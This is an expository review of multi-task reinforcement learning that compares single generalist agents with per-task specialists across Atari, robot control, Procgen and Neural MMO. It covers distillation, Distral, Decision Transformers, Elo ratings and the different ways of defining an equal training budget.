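ScaleZero, the mixture-of-experts agent that Pu and colleagues built for tasks as varied as Atari games, has nine small subnetworks, called experts, in each block of its network. One expert handles every input, and a learned router sends each piece of input to one of the other eight. An unused expert doesn't affect the prediction, so its gradient is zero. Two games that use different experts therefore cannot interfere with each other in those experts.

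Pu and colleagues derive an approximate upper limit on the conflict that remains in the routed experts once the routing has settled:

expected conflict ≈ G × U / (ab)

Here G is the greatest conflict possible in any one expert, *a* and *b* are the numbers of experts that the two games use, and U is the number they share. The limit is G/4 if each game uses two experts and the games share one, and it is close to zero if they share none.

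Measurements on eight games broadly agree with this account. Each game relied on fewer experts as training went on. Conflict was lower in these layers than in the layers of an ordinary network, though the shared expert had more conflict than the others. The design had little effect on conflict at the output of the image encoder, which all the games still share.

The resulting scores are about level with the specialists'. On the 26 Atari games, ScaleZero's mean human-normalised score was 0.01 higher than that of the 26 single-task agents, and its median was 0.05 lower. Pu and colleagues take the higher mean as evidence of net positive transfer, and attribute the lower median to a few games that are hard to explore or have unusual rules, such as Private Eye. A lead of 0.01 is weak evidence of transfer. The explanation of the median is not fully convincing either, because a few failures usually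 lower a mean more than a median. ScaleZero probably also scored somewhat below the specialists on more ordinary games.

On 18 robot-control tasks the pattern was reversed, with ScaleZero having a higher median than the specialists (887 against 875) but a lower mean (770 against 787). Pu and colleagues emphasise the median there, whereas they emphasised the mean on Atari. The specialists scored higher on 11 of the 18 tasks. ScaleZero matched the specialists on three of the four text adventures and scored slightly lower on the other. Across the three suites, the results support the view that ScaleZero performs about as well as the specialists, which is still a considerable achievement for one network.

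A generalist can have fewer weights than a full set of specialists but take more compute to train. The Atari version of ScaleZero has 366 million weights, while each specialist has 43.8 million, or about 1.1 billion for all 26. ScaleZero trained for about six days on eight GPUs, or about 48 GPU-days. Each specialist took about seven hours on one GPU, or fewer than eight GPU-days for all 26.

Pu and colleagues used a second technique to reduce the amount of practice needed, which stops training on tasks the agent has solved and adds small sets of new weights for the remaining ones. On the robot-control tasks, the agent then reached the specialists' level with 71.5% of the interactions ScaleZero otherwise needed. They have not yet tested this technique on Atari, where it might save more interactions because the tasks differ more in difficulty.

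*Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on the 26 games. Its single agent has a mean score of 110.4%, against 114.2% for 26 separate agents using an earlier method, STORM. The single agent has half as many weights as the 26 combined. It too shares only some of its weights across all the games. A warm-up phase groups the games by the similarity of their gradients, and each group gets its own image encoder and critic.

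### When tasks help one another

The clearest gains come from tasks that share a body or a world. Nauman and colleagues found that tasks for the same robot body usually helped one another, while tasks in suites with several bodies only sometimes did. BRC still learned the tasks that did not help one another, but a little more slowly. This fits the contrast between DMLab-30, where every level has the same camera and controls, and Atari, where the best generalists roughly match their specialists.

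Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* that agents which learn by acting should practise more tasks rather than practise each task for longer. They reason that two tasks may require different actions in the same situation, so updates to a shared policy can conflict. But the laws of physics are the same for both tasks, so an agent that learns to predict the effects of its actions can use experience from either to improve the same predictions. Varied tasks also keep the agent from fitting only the few situations that one task produces.

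They tested the idea with EZ-M, an agent that plans with a learned model, on the same family of humanoid tasks that BRC used. EZ-M outscored strong competing agents within a million interactions, using three training seeds. As the number of tasks grew, EZ-M learned more efficiently, while agents without a learned model got worse or stopped improving. BRC is an exception, since it has no such model and still improved with more humanoid tasks, so a learned model may make sharing easier but isn't essential. This argument also wouldn't help much with Pong and Seaquest, which have no common physics to learn.

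A network can also learn several tasks without any of them helping the others. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared language-model agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated apps. One model trained on all the tasks together, and two specialists trained separately. Every trained model beat the original model, but none of the differences between the trained models was statistically significant (p ≥ 0.56). The joint model showed no measurable harm from interference or gain from transfer, although this comparison could miss a small effect in either direction.

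## Training specialists first and combining them

The two approaches can be combined by first training specialists separately by trial and error, then training a single network, the student, to copy them all. Copying is easier than trial and error because the student learns which action its specialist teacher would take on each screen. It doesn't have to find rewards by chance, and the right answer stays the same while it learns. If interference between tasks does most of its harm during trial and error, the student could keep most of the specialists' skill.

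One objection to this approach is that every specialist must be trained before the student can start. Another is that a student that only copies its teachers may never play better than they do.

### The distillation loss

Distillation means training one network to imitate the outputs of others. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, used it to copy DQN specialists. The method first turns DQN's predicted return q for each action into a probability:

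p(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(q(b)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions b. The temperature τ controls how much of the probability goes to the best action. Suppose a teacher predicts returns of 2.00, 1.98 and 1.90 for three actions. With τ at 1, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, so the student learns very little from them. With τ at 0.01, the value Rusu and colleagues chose, they are 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero.

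The student has its own probabilities, p<sub>S</sub>. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets, summed over tasks i, recorded screens s and actions a:

L = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(a|s) ln [p<sub>i</sub>(a|s) / p<sub>S</sub>(a|s)]

The divergence is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities to the actions. If the student assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to the three actions in the example, that screen adds about 0.35 to the loss.

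Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 in every game, so a game with large returns no longer produces large errors. Rusu and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's predicted returns. In Breakout, such a student reached 34% of its teacher's score, while one trained on the divergence reached 95%. The best action is often only slightly better than the next best, and an error measure based on returns gives that small difference little weight.

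### The first students on Atari

On three Atari games, one student network averaged 116.9% of its teachers' scores, while a DQN of the same design trained directly on the games averaged 83.5%. Nearly all of the student's advantage over its teachers came from Q\*bert, where it scored 150%. The Pong and Freeway teachers were already close to the maximum score. Rusu and colleagues then trained a student four times the size of one teacher on ten games. It averaged 89.3% of its teachers' scores, ranging from 31.8% on Space Invaders to 154.7% on Seaquest, and beat its teachers on five games. In preliminary trials, direct DQN training on the ten games did no better than chance on most of them.

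Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov posted a very similar method, *Actor-Mimic* (2015), on the same day, as the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out. It used nearly the same loss, but the student played during training, and the teachers showed what they would have done on the screens the student reached. A student that has seen only its teacher's play gets no guidance on how to recover from mistakes the teacher never makes. Under simplifying assumptions, the reward lost to imperfect copying grows in proportion to the length of play if the student chooses the actions during training, and with the square of the length if only the teacher does.

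Their student learned eight games with a network the same size as a single teacher's. The table gives the student's score as a percentage of the teachers' scores, first using each agent's average over its last ten tests and then using its best test.

| Game | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 288% | 108% |
| Breakout | 127% | 98% |
| Enduro | 109% | 85% |
| Boxing | 94% | 93% |
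| Pong | 78% | 93% |
| Space Invaders | 68% | 64% |
| Crazy Climber | 59% | 63% |
| Seaquest | 28% | 24% |

The student beat its teachers on three games by average score but on only one by best score. DQN's results fluctuate widely. The Atlantis specialist, for example, averaged 57,279 over its last ten tests but had once scored 541,000. Much of the student's apparent advantage may therefore come from steadier play rather than new skill.

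It is still surprising that eight games fit into a network built for one. Rusu and colleagues found that a network needs far fewer weights to play a game than to learn it. Single-game students with a fifteenth of their teachers' weights matched the teachers' scores on average. The researchers suggest that a DQN network needs the extra weights because it has to represent a series of policies during training, whereas a student learns only the final one.

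Both papers compared distillation with a weak baseline, direct training with DQN. This was three years before PopArt solved many of the problems caused by differing reward scales. The 2015 results show that distillation avoids these problems, but they don't show that the problems are unavoidable in direct training.

Parisotto and colleagues also used a larger student, trained on 13 games, as the starting point for learning new ones. In Breakout, which resembles Pong, one of the 13 games, the pretrained network scored 216 after three million frames, while a network that started from random weights scored 29. Pretraining hurt performance in Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike any of the 13. After ten million frames, the pretrained network scored 23 and the one that started from random weights scored 34.

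### Specialists that learn from the student

In these methods the specialists gain nothing from one another. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, let a shared policy and the specialists train together, each influencing the other. The method maximises

J = Σ<sub>i</sub> E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> ( R<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>KL</sub> ln(π<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>0</sub>) − c<sub>Ent</sub> ln π<sub>i</sub> ) ]

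Here R<sub>i</sub> is the reward on task i, π<sub>i</sub> is the probability that task i's specialist gave to the action it took, and π<sub>0</sub> is the shared policy's probability for the same action. The constants c<sub>KL</sub> and c<sub>Ent</sub> set the strength of the two added terms.

The c<sub>KL</sub> term penalizes a specialist for departing from the shared policy. If the shared policy turns left at a given point with probability 0.1 and a specialist does so with probability 0.9, each left turn there reduces the specialist's reward by c<sub>KL</sub> × ln 9, or about 2.2c<sub>KL</sub>. The specialist therefore keeps favouring left turns only if they bring enough extra reward. The shared policy learns to imitate the specialists' average behaviour. In a simple world of two rooms joined by a corridor, where each task had its goal in a different place, it learned to keep going in the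 same direction along the corridor, which is useful whatever the goal.

The c<sub>Ent</sub> term rewards varied actions. Without it, a specialist that solved an easy task early could pull the shared policy towards its own solution, and the shared policy could then pull every other specialist the same way before they had found any reward.

Teh and colleagues tested several versions of Distral in DeepMind Lab. On eight mazes and on four navigation tasks, Distral learned faster and reached higher final scores than separate specialists, a single joint network, and a joint network with a separate part for each task. On eight laser-tag levels, which differ more from one another, Distral clearly beat the joint network but was not significantly better than separate specialists, the strongest alternative. This fits the earlier evidence that sharing helps most when tasks are alike. But Distral's main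 scores come from a separate policy for each task, so they are mostly evidence that specialists can benefit from shared experience, and weaker evidence of how well one policy can replace them all.

### From generalist to specialists and back

It may also be a mistake to start by training specialists from scratch. In *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) studied Procgen, a suite of 16 games in which a program generates the levels. They call an agent a specialist if it practises only a few levels of a game, and a generalist if it practises them all. The generalist improved faster at first but then stalled, while the specialists started slowly but scored higher in the end.

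They illustrate one cause with a maze in which a long corridor leads to five possible goals, and a number specifies which one the agent should reach. The number makes no difference in the corridor, so the generalist learns to ignore it and then heads for the middle goal every time. A specialist with only one goal can succeed without using the number.

Their method therefore starts and ends with a generalist. For most of the Procgen games it works as follows:

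1. Train one generalist on all 1,024 training levels until its score, smoothed over time, stops rising by more than a small margin.
2. Pick the 300 levels where it does worst. Optionally, train it a little longer on those levels alone.
3. Copy its weights into 75 specialists, and train each one on four of the 300 levels.
4. Record good play by the specialists on their own levels, and by the generalist on the rest.
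5. Resume the generalist's training on all the levels. It still learns from the game's rewards, but an extra term in the loss makes it more likely to choose the recorded actions.

Jia and colleagues compared this with PPO, the standard algorithm they used in the first step, on the seven games that were hardest for PPO. The scores are averages of five runs.

| Game | PPO, training levels | With specialists, training levels | PPO, new levels | With specialists, new levels |
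|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 24.6 | 31.1 | 24.3 | 30.0 |
| BossFight | 8.6 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| Chaser | 8.5 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Dodgeball | 13.7 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 14.1 |
| FruitBot | 30.1 | 31.9 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| Plunder | 10.5 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| StarPilot | 39.4 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 48.7 |

Using specialists raised scores on new levels by between 5% and 38%. The comparison is fairly strict because the training budget includes the specialists' practice. With PPG, a better basic algorithm, scores rose less, from 28.0 to 30.9 on new BigFish levels and from 11.1 to 11.6 on BossFight. Specialists may therefore help less as direct training improves. On Meta-World, the method raised the success rate from 58% to 78% on ten tasks and from 31% to 44% on fifty.

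The last step was essential. When the generalist only imitated the recordings, it scored 25.3 on the BigFish training levels and 22.1 on new ones, and on the new levels it did worse than plain PPO. Jia and colleagues suggest that the 75 specialists handle similar situations in different ways, which makes their play hard to copy. An agent that also receives the game's rewards can find out which way works.

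### Learning from recordings

A student can learn from recordings of its teachers' play without access to the teachers themselves. Gato, the network for games, robots and language, learned this way, as have later agents for commercial games. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) recorded strong specialist agents in simulated environments, including Atari, DeepMind Lab and Meta-World, and kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained return. Gato, which has 1.2 billion weights, learned to predict the next recorded action much as a language model predicts the next word.

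Gato reached more than half of the specialists' score on over 450 of 604 control tasks. On Atari, it matched or beat the average human on 23 games, but the agents that produced the recordings it was trained on still scored higher.

Reed and colleagues then trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human on 44 of 51 games. On the other seven, the recorded agents it learned from were also below human level, as one would expect if the network mostly copied their strategies and discovered few of its own. The full version of Gato scored lower, which suggests that it lacked the capacity for so many different tasks.

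Copying works best when the tasks are alike and the teachers are nearly perfect. A much smaller version, with 79 million weights, learned from recordings of 50 Meta-World specialists and succeeded 96.6% of the time across the 50 tasks. Specialists are far harder to copy on Atari. A similar agent, described in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), had an interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) of 65.8% of its teachers' performance across all its tasks, but only 14.1% on the 57 Atari games.

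Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, kept the bad play as well as the good. Their recordings cover DQN agents at every stage of learning on 41 Atari games, 4.1 billion steps in all. A network that simply copied them would often play like a beginner, so theirs predicts the return that will follow as well as the action. During play it first picks a return R, with a weight that favours high ones, and then picks an action that fits that return:

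weight(R) = P(R) × exp(10(R − R<sub>low</sub>)/(R<sub>high</sub> − R<sub>low</sub>))

P(R) is the network's estimate of how likely the return is. Returns run from −20 to 100, so 30 extra points multiply the weight by about 12. If the network assigns a probability of 40% to a return of 30 and 5% to a return of 60, the weights are in the ratio 0.40 to 0.61, and the agent is more likely to aim for 60. A return with a probability of zero has a weight of zero.

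The largest version, with 200 million weights, had an interquartile mean of 126% of human performance, above the recordings' average of 101%. That average is easy to exceed because it includes the teachers' early attempts. Lee and colleagues also compared the student's three best episodes on each game with the best score in the recordings, and the student scored much higher on a number of games. This is better evidence of new skill, though counting only the three best episodes inflates the student's results.

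Specialists trained on single games still scored highest. The student beat generalists that learned by playing, but the main one in the comparison was a variant of DQN with a median of 68%. Lee and colleagues put plain IMPALA at 70% on the same games, and PopArt had already nearly doubled plain IMPALA's median on Atari-57. Lee and colleagues also trained each model only once because training took so long.

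They then adapted the network to the five held-out games, using 1% of the recordings for each. It did better on all five than networks prepared by other methods, and better than a network trained from scratch. The network trained from scratch used a different algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate how much the other 41 games helped. Earlier training may not help with every new game. When Reed and colleagues adapted versions of Gato to Boxing, a held-out game, a network with random starting weights seemed to learn it better than any of those versions.

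### Reinforcement learning after imitation

A generalist that only imitates specialists may be limited by them, so a natural next step is to train it further with reinforcement learning. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 7-billion-weight model that operates computer programs through the mouse and keyboard. The model at first completed 11.3% of the test tasks in five programs, including an image editor and a word processor. Reinforcement learning on all five together raised this to 30.6%, while five specialists, one per program, averaged 32.2%. Sun and colleagues then trained a new generalist to imitate 3,500 of the specialists' successful attempts. After further reinforcement learning on all five programs, it completed 34.5% of the tasks.

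That generalist beat the specialists in every program, by between 0.7 and 3.8 points. Imitation alone does not seem to have been enough, since a generalist trained only by supervised learning scored 27.9%, below the generalist trained directly with reinforcement learning. The final agent also appears to have benefited from more total training than the direct generalist, counting the specialists' practice, the imitation and the second round of reinforcement learning. This may explain some of its 3.9-point lead over the direct generalist.

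*UniDex-ViTac* (Lee, Heo and Yang, 2026) compares the two routes on a better-matched budget, using a simulated robot hand trained to grasp and lift ten objects. A student that learned from 10,000 successful attempts by ten specialists succeeded 68.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a single agent that learned all ten objects directly by reinforcement learning. The specialists had 1,000 updates each and the direct agent had 10,000, so both routes used the same amount of reinforcement learning. The student's only additional training was the imitation.

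The specialists succeeded 94.3% of the time, 26 points more than their student. They had privileged information, including each object's exact position, mass and friction, and a recorded human movement to follow. The student had only the robot's joint positions, a depth camera's view and four touch signals. It still outperformed the direct agent, even though the direct agent had the same information as the specialists.

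But the lack of information probably does not explain the whole gap. Another student, which knew each object's identity and exact position but had no touch signals, reached only 53.4%, and one with the same information but a different network design reached 20.2%. Both learned from the same 10,000 attempts, so the student's design matters a good deal.

A loss of 26 points is not inevitable either. The generalist robot-arm agent in *RoboCat* (2023) also worked from camera images, while its simulated teachers knew the objects' exact positions. Its performance was within 10% of theirs on every family of simulated building tasks except tower building.

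### The price of the teachers

This approach takes more work as the number of tasks grows, because each new task needs a specialist or a recording of one playing. Rusu and colleagues used 500 hours of teacher play for most of their students, but 34,000 hours for the student that learned ten games. The teachers had also needed practice to learn the games. Designers can avoid training and recording teachers by using existing recordings, but only for tasks that someone else's agents have already learned.

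The combined agent is smaller than the set of specialists it replaces, which partly makes up for the extra training. The ten-game student has 6.8 million weights, against 16.9 million for its ten teachers together. The training can also be shortened. Jia and colleagues found that specialists needed less practice and learned more when they started from a partly trained generalist instead of random weights.

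## A direct comparison in Neural MMO, and what counts as an equal budget

Comparisons of specialists and generalists often change several things at once. IMPALA's Atari generalist used population-based training while its specialists used fixed settings, and the PopArt generalist beat specialists trained with an older learning algorithm. Choe and colleagues kept more conditions equal. They trained both kinds of agent in Neural MMO with the same algorithm and network design, and compared them on the same games. The amount of training still differed, and the size of the difference depends on how training is counted.

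### Seven minigames in one world

The Meta MMO environment has seven goals, all set in the Neural MMO world. Team Battle comes from a 2022 research competition, and the multi-task game comes from another in 2023.

| Minigame | Goal | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Stay alive until the episode ends | Full |
| Team Battle | Be the last team standing | Full and mini |
| Multi-task | Complete a randomly assigned task, with every agent for itself | Full |
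| Protect the King | Eliminate the other teams while keeping your own leader alive | Mini |
| Race to the Center | Reach the centre tile first | Mini |
| King of the Hill | Capture the centre tile and hold it | Mini |
| Sandwich | Defeat all the other teams and survive, despite scripted attackers and a shrinking map | Mini |

The full configuration keeps all of Neural MMO's systems, including items, professions and the market. The mini configuration drops those three and leaves mostly movement, foraging and combat. Its agent has less to observe and fewer actions to choose from, so its network is smaller, with 1.74 million weights instead of 3.33 million. Within each configuration, the generalist's network is the same size as a specialist's, even though the generalist has to learn more games.

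In most of these minigames every agent has the same goal, but in the multi-task game each agent receives its own. A network trained only on the multi-task game therefore still has to learn many tasks. Comparing it with the generalist is a comparison between a narrower and a wider range of tasks, and neither network is strictly a specialist.

### How the agents trained

All the agents learned with PPO, the algorithm that Jia and colleagues used on Procgen. After a batch of play, PPO takes each recorded action and works out two numbers. One is A, the amount by which the outcome beat the network's expectation. The other is ω, the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO then adjusts the weights to increase

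min(ωA, clip(ω, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" keeps ω between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a probability of 0.50 turned out well. Raising its probability to 0.60 increases the objective, but raising it further does not. One lucky batch therefore has little power to change the policy drastically.

In competitive games, what an agent learns also depends on its opponents. Choe and colleagues used historical self-play, in which saved earlier versions of a network play alongside the current one. An agent that played only against its current self might learn tricks that work against that style of play and forget how to beat other styles.

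Each specialist trained on one minigame for 100 million agent steps. One generalist trained on the three full-configuration games and another on the five mini-configuration games, for 400 million agent steps each. Each time a map reset, the training procedure picked the next minigame uniformly at random. The network could identify the game only from the rule flags and the arbitrary hash of the reward code, so it had to learn through play that Team Battle and Protect the King both reward fighting well.

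In Neural MMO, 100 million agent steps take only 781,250 ticks of the game clock when all 128 characters are alive. The characters share a map, so much of their experience overlaps. The same number of agent steps on Atari would come from far more separate episodes, so step counts are hard to compare between the two suites.

### Elo ratings

Raw rewards can mislead in games like these. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a guide for developers who train game agents, explains that reward in an adversarial game depends entirely on the opponent's skill. Choe and colleagues therefore saved checkpoints (copies of a network's weights) at different points in training and had specialist and generalist checkpoints play in the same games. They computed Elo ratings from the results of every minigame except the multi-task one, which has its own score over 63 tasks.

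Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system for chess. If agents A and B have ratings R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, the expected score for A is

E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. RTS Arena, a site that rates language models, scripted bots and people on one scale, gives two reference points: a lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. After each match, A's rating moves towards the result:

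R′<sub>A</sub> = R<sub>A</sub> + K(S<sub>A</sub> − E<sub>A</sub>)

S<sub>A</sub> is the actual score and K controls how fast ratings change. Suppose A has 1,100 points, B has 1,000 and K is 32. A's expected score is then 0.64, so A gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a loss.

The formula is for two players, but a Neural MMO game can have 16 teams or 128 separate competitors. Choe and colleagues therefore compare the policies' scores from each game in pairs and count the higher score as a win. If four checkpoints finish with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the six pairs give them three, two, one and zero wins. The margin has no effect, so 0.9 against 0.1 counts the same as 0.6 against 0.5. All six results come from a single game on a single map, so they are weaker evidence than results from six separate games.

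This conversion also changes what a "win" means in some games. In Survival, two agents can both stay alive to the end, so one can succeed without the other failing. The rating there measures which agent tends to survive longer in the same group, whereas in Team Battle it measures which agent eliminates the other, or at least outlasts it while others do the eliminating.

Adding 500 points to every Elo rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so only the differences between ratings matter, and these depend on which other players are in the pool. Suppose a generalist and a specialist each win half of their matches against each other. If they are the only two players, they get equal ratings. Suppose an early, half-trained checkpoint then joins the pool, and the generalist beats it 95% of the time while the specialist beats it 80% of the time. If every pair plays the same number of matches,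 the best-fitting ratings put the generalist about 43 points ahead of the specialist. That gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of 56% against the specialist, although the generalist wins only half of those matches.

The discrepancy arises because Elo rates each player's strength with one number. That number can't describe an agent that is especially good at beating weak opponents, or a set of players who beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo often predicts win rates well even in games that break its assumptions, so these limits are a reason to distrust small gaps rather than ignore the ratings. But the Meta MMO pools contain checkpoints from different stages of training, so part of a generalist's rating could come from reliable wins over unfinished agents. The ratings also can't show how the agents would do against people or another team's agents. Because each game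 has its own pool, a rating in Team Battle can't be compared with one in King of the Hill.

### The results, game by game

The generalist did better than the specialists in six of eight comparisons and roughly tied in the other two. In the full configuration, it finished with higher ratings in Survival and Team Battle and roughly tied with the multi-task specialist on the 63 tasks. In the mini configuration, it roughly tied in Sandwich and did better in the other four games.

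The multi-task tie is the least informative of the eight, because both agents had completion rates below 16%. They may have tied only because neither had learned enough for a difference to appear. With longer training, the generalist's extra experience might have helped it, or having to learn three games with one network might have begun to hurt its performance.

The generalist's leads in the mini configuration are consistent with skills being shared between games. Team Battle, Protect the King and King of the Hill all involve fighting other teams, and King of the Hill also requires a team to reach the centre of the map, which is the goal of Race to the Center. Sandwich adds scripted attackers and a shrinking map, and the other games may be less useful practice for those. But the experiment can't confirm these explanations, because each configuration had only one generalist, trained on one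 combination of games. Finding out which games helped which would require training more generalists, each with a different game left out.

Choe and colleagues caution that the minigames are closely related. They all use the same tiles, controls and rules for food, water and combat, so a generalist that learns to drink before its water runs out can use that skill in all of them. The result is therefore much closer to the one on DMLab-30, where a generalist also slightly outscored specialists, than to the results on Atari. It is good evidence that one small network can learn several goals in one world without losing to specialists, but it provides little evidence about games with different worlds and controls.

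### How much practice each agent had

The project's public code repository, *Meta MMO*, describes the generalist as matching or outperforming specialists trained for the same number of steps on the game in question. For the finished agents, the step counts can match only roughly. If the generalists divided their 400 million steps evenly among the games, they trained for about 133 million steps per game in the three-game set and 80 million in the five-game set, compared with 100 million for each specialist.

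The actual split was uneven. The training procedure chose each game equally often, but some games produce more agent steps per episode than others. A character that dies stops producing steps, and a race can end as soon as somebody wins it. If an average episode of game i produces L<sub>i</sub> agent steps, then over a long run

share of game i = L<sub>i</sub> / (L<sub>1</sub> + L<sub>2</sub> + … + L<sub>n</sub>)

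If one of the five games produces three times as many steps per episode as each of the others, it takes up three sevenths of the training steps, or 171 million, and each of the other four gets 57 million. These shares can also change as the agents learn to survive longer or win sooner.

Choe and colleagues plot each game's share of the training and note that some games took up more than an even share, but they do not state the figures in the text. In the five-game set, the generalist trained for 400 million steps in total and led in four games. It cannot have had more than 100 million steps on each of those four, so in at least one of them it beat a specialist that had trained on that game for at least as many steps. Extra training on that game can't explain the lead, which leaves positive transfer or a lucky training seed.

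The three-game set offers no such guarantee, because the generalist could have trained for more than 100 million steps on each game. Its leads in Survival and Team Battle may come partly from a third more training.

The training times follow from the step counts. In the full configuration, the generalist took 37 hours and 17 minutes, while its three specialists together took 30 hours and 1 minute. In the mini configuration, the generalist took 16 hours and 17 minutes, while the five specialists took 20 hours and 15 minutes. That is roughly 3,000 steps a second for the full generalist and 2,800 for its specialists, and about 6,800 and 6,900 in the mini configuration. A generalist step takes about as long as a specialist step, so the generalist took longer than the three specialists because it trained for 400 million steps to their 300 million, and less time than the five specialists because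 they trained for 500 million.

The table puts the different counts side by side.

| Quantity | Three full games: specialists | Three full games: generalist | Five mini games: specialists | Five mini games: generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per game | 100M | 133M on average | 100M | 80M on average |
| Steps per network | 100M | 400M | 100M | 400M |
| Total steps | 300M | 400M | 500M | 400M |
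| Total training time | 30 h 1 min | 37 h 17 min | 20 h 15 min | 16 h 17 min |
| Weights per network | 3.33M | 3.33M | 1.74M | 1.74M |
| Total weights | 10.0M | 3.33M | 8.7M | 1.74M |

The five-game result is more impressive than the three-game result because the generalist matched or beat all five specialists with fewer total steps, less training time and a fifth of the weights. In the three-game set, the generalist had a larger budget by every measure except weights.

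### Rival definitions of an equal budget

Researchers who want to measure positive transfer usually hold the steps on the target task equal. If a specialist has trained for 100 million steps on King of the Hill, and a generalist has trained for the same 100 million plus 400 million on four other games, any lead the generalist has must come from the other games or from chance. This comparison suits the scientific question of whether tasks help one another, but it can overstate the generalist's practical advantage because it ignores the additional 400 million steps.

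Giving each network the same number of steps favours the specialist. A generalist with 100 million steps for five games has about 20 million for each, and transfer between games would have to be very strong to make up for a fivefold difference in training. Equal steps per network is still the right comparison for someone who needs only one game and could use all 400 million steps on it. The Meta MMO specialists stopped at 100 million, so the study does not show whether a specialist trained for 400 million steps, as the generalist was, would have overtaken it.

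For someone who needs all five games, it is fairest to compare total training steps across the whole set. If those steps are split evenly, this is the same as comparing steps per task. By this standard, the mini generalist won with a 20% smaller budget, while the full generalist had a budget a third larger than those of the agents it was compared with.

Gradient steps, the number of times training updates the weights, are a measure of computation. PPO normally uses each batch of play a fixed number of times and then discards it, so gradient steps rise in proportion to agent steps and the two counts give much the same answer. The counts can differ for agents that store experience and train on it repeatedly, because such an agent can make ten times as many updates from the same data. Counting updates tends to favour a generalist, because each update can serve many tasks at once. It can also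 favour an agent trained with larger batches, as the BRC generalist was.

Network size, by contrast, can favor the specialists. When all the networks are the same size, five specialists have five times as many weights in total as the generalist, and each specialist can use all of its weights for one game. Matching the total would give the mini generalist 8.7 million weights instead of 1.74 million. Nauman and colleagues found on other tasks that generalists kept improving at sizes where specialists had stopped, so a larger generalist might have done even better. Choe and colleagues' use of equal networks is therefore a conservative way to measure the generalist's lead.

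Papers often count only the final training run and leave out tuning. PufferAI, the company behind the fast reinforcement-learning library PufferLib, used to make about 200 runs with different settings for every environment to get good baselines, according to its *PufferLib 3.0*. At that rate, tuning five specialists separately would take 200 × 5 × 100 million steps, or 100 billion, and tuning one generalist would take 200 × 400 million, or 80 billion. Either figure is 200 times the budget for training the final agents. Separate tuning favours specialists, since each gets settings that suit its own game. Using the same settings for all the specialists removes that advantage, as it did in IMPALA's comparison on DMLab-30.

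PufferAI reports that lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, over the course of a run makes a tremendous difference. This can skew a comparison between a finished specialist and a generalist checkpoint taken from the middle of a longer run. Even if both have trained for the same number of steps, the checkpoint hasn't had the final stage of training at a low learning rate. The comparison could therefore understate what the generalist would score if its run had been planned for that budget from the start.

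Of these measures, hours of training go out of date fastest. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) lists a third version of Neural MMO among the simulators the library supports, and PufferAI now trains networks of 2 to 3 million weights on Neural MMO at 500,000 to a million steps a second. At those speeds, 400 million steps would take between 7 and 13 minutes instead of 37 hours. The game, the software and the hardware have all changed, so the two times aren't directly comparable. But repeating the experiment with longer-trained specialists, several combinations of games and many seeds should now take little computing time.

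### Matching 57 specialists frame for frame

Hessel and colleagues compared their PopArt generalist with 57 DQN specialists on Atari, giving each side a total of 11.4 billion frames, or 200 million per specialist. The generalist passed ordinary DQN's performance within two and a half days of training.

The frame counts match, but the generalist used a newer algorithm and a deeper network. The comparison therefore shows that the 2018 generalist was better than the 2015 specialists, but it does not isolate the effect of sharing one network. Choe and colleagues' experiment is more informative about this effect because it keeps the algorithm and network the same.

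The count of 11.4 billion frames also covers only one of the 24 copies that population-based training ran in parallel on Atari. If every copy processed as many frames, the whole population used about 274 billion. Similarly, the 57 × 200 million frames for DQN exclude the work its designers did to try out settings before the final runs.

A better training method can matter more than any of these distinctions. On DMLab-30, Hessel and colleagues combined PopArt with pixel control, an extra training task that uses changes in the image and needs no reward from the game. The resulting agent matched their IMPALA baseline with less than a tenth of the data. The Meta MMO definitions of the generalist's budget differ by at most a factor of five. A tenfold gain could therefore reverse a comparison if only one side used the better method, even if researchers had carefully matched the frames.

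### Sixteen robot tasks at once

A robot-control study, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), separates data from computation more cleanly. The researchers started with π<sub>0.5</sub>, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. They then improved it through practice in simulation, either on one task or on many at once.

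Most tasks came from MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated homes, and each required the robot to pick up a particular object in a particular scene. The starting model succeeded about 30% of the time. In each of ten rounds, the robot attempted every task 20 times and then trained on the results. The main results are averages over three seeds.

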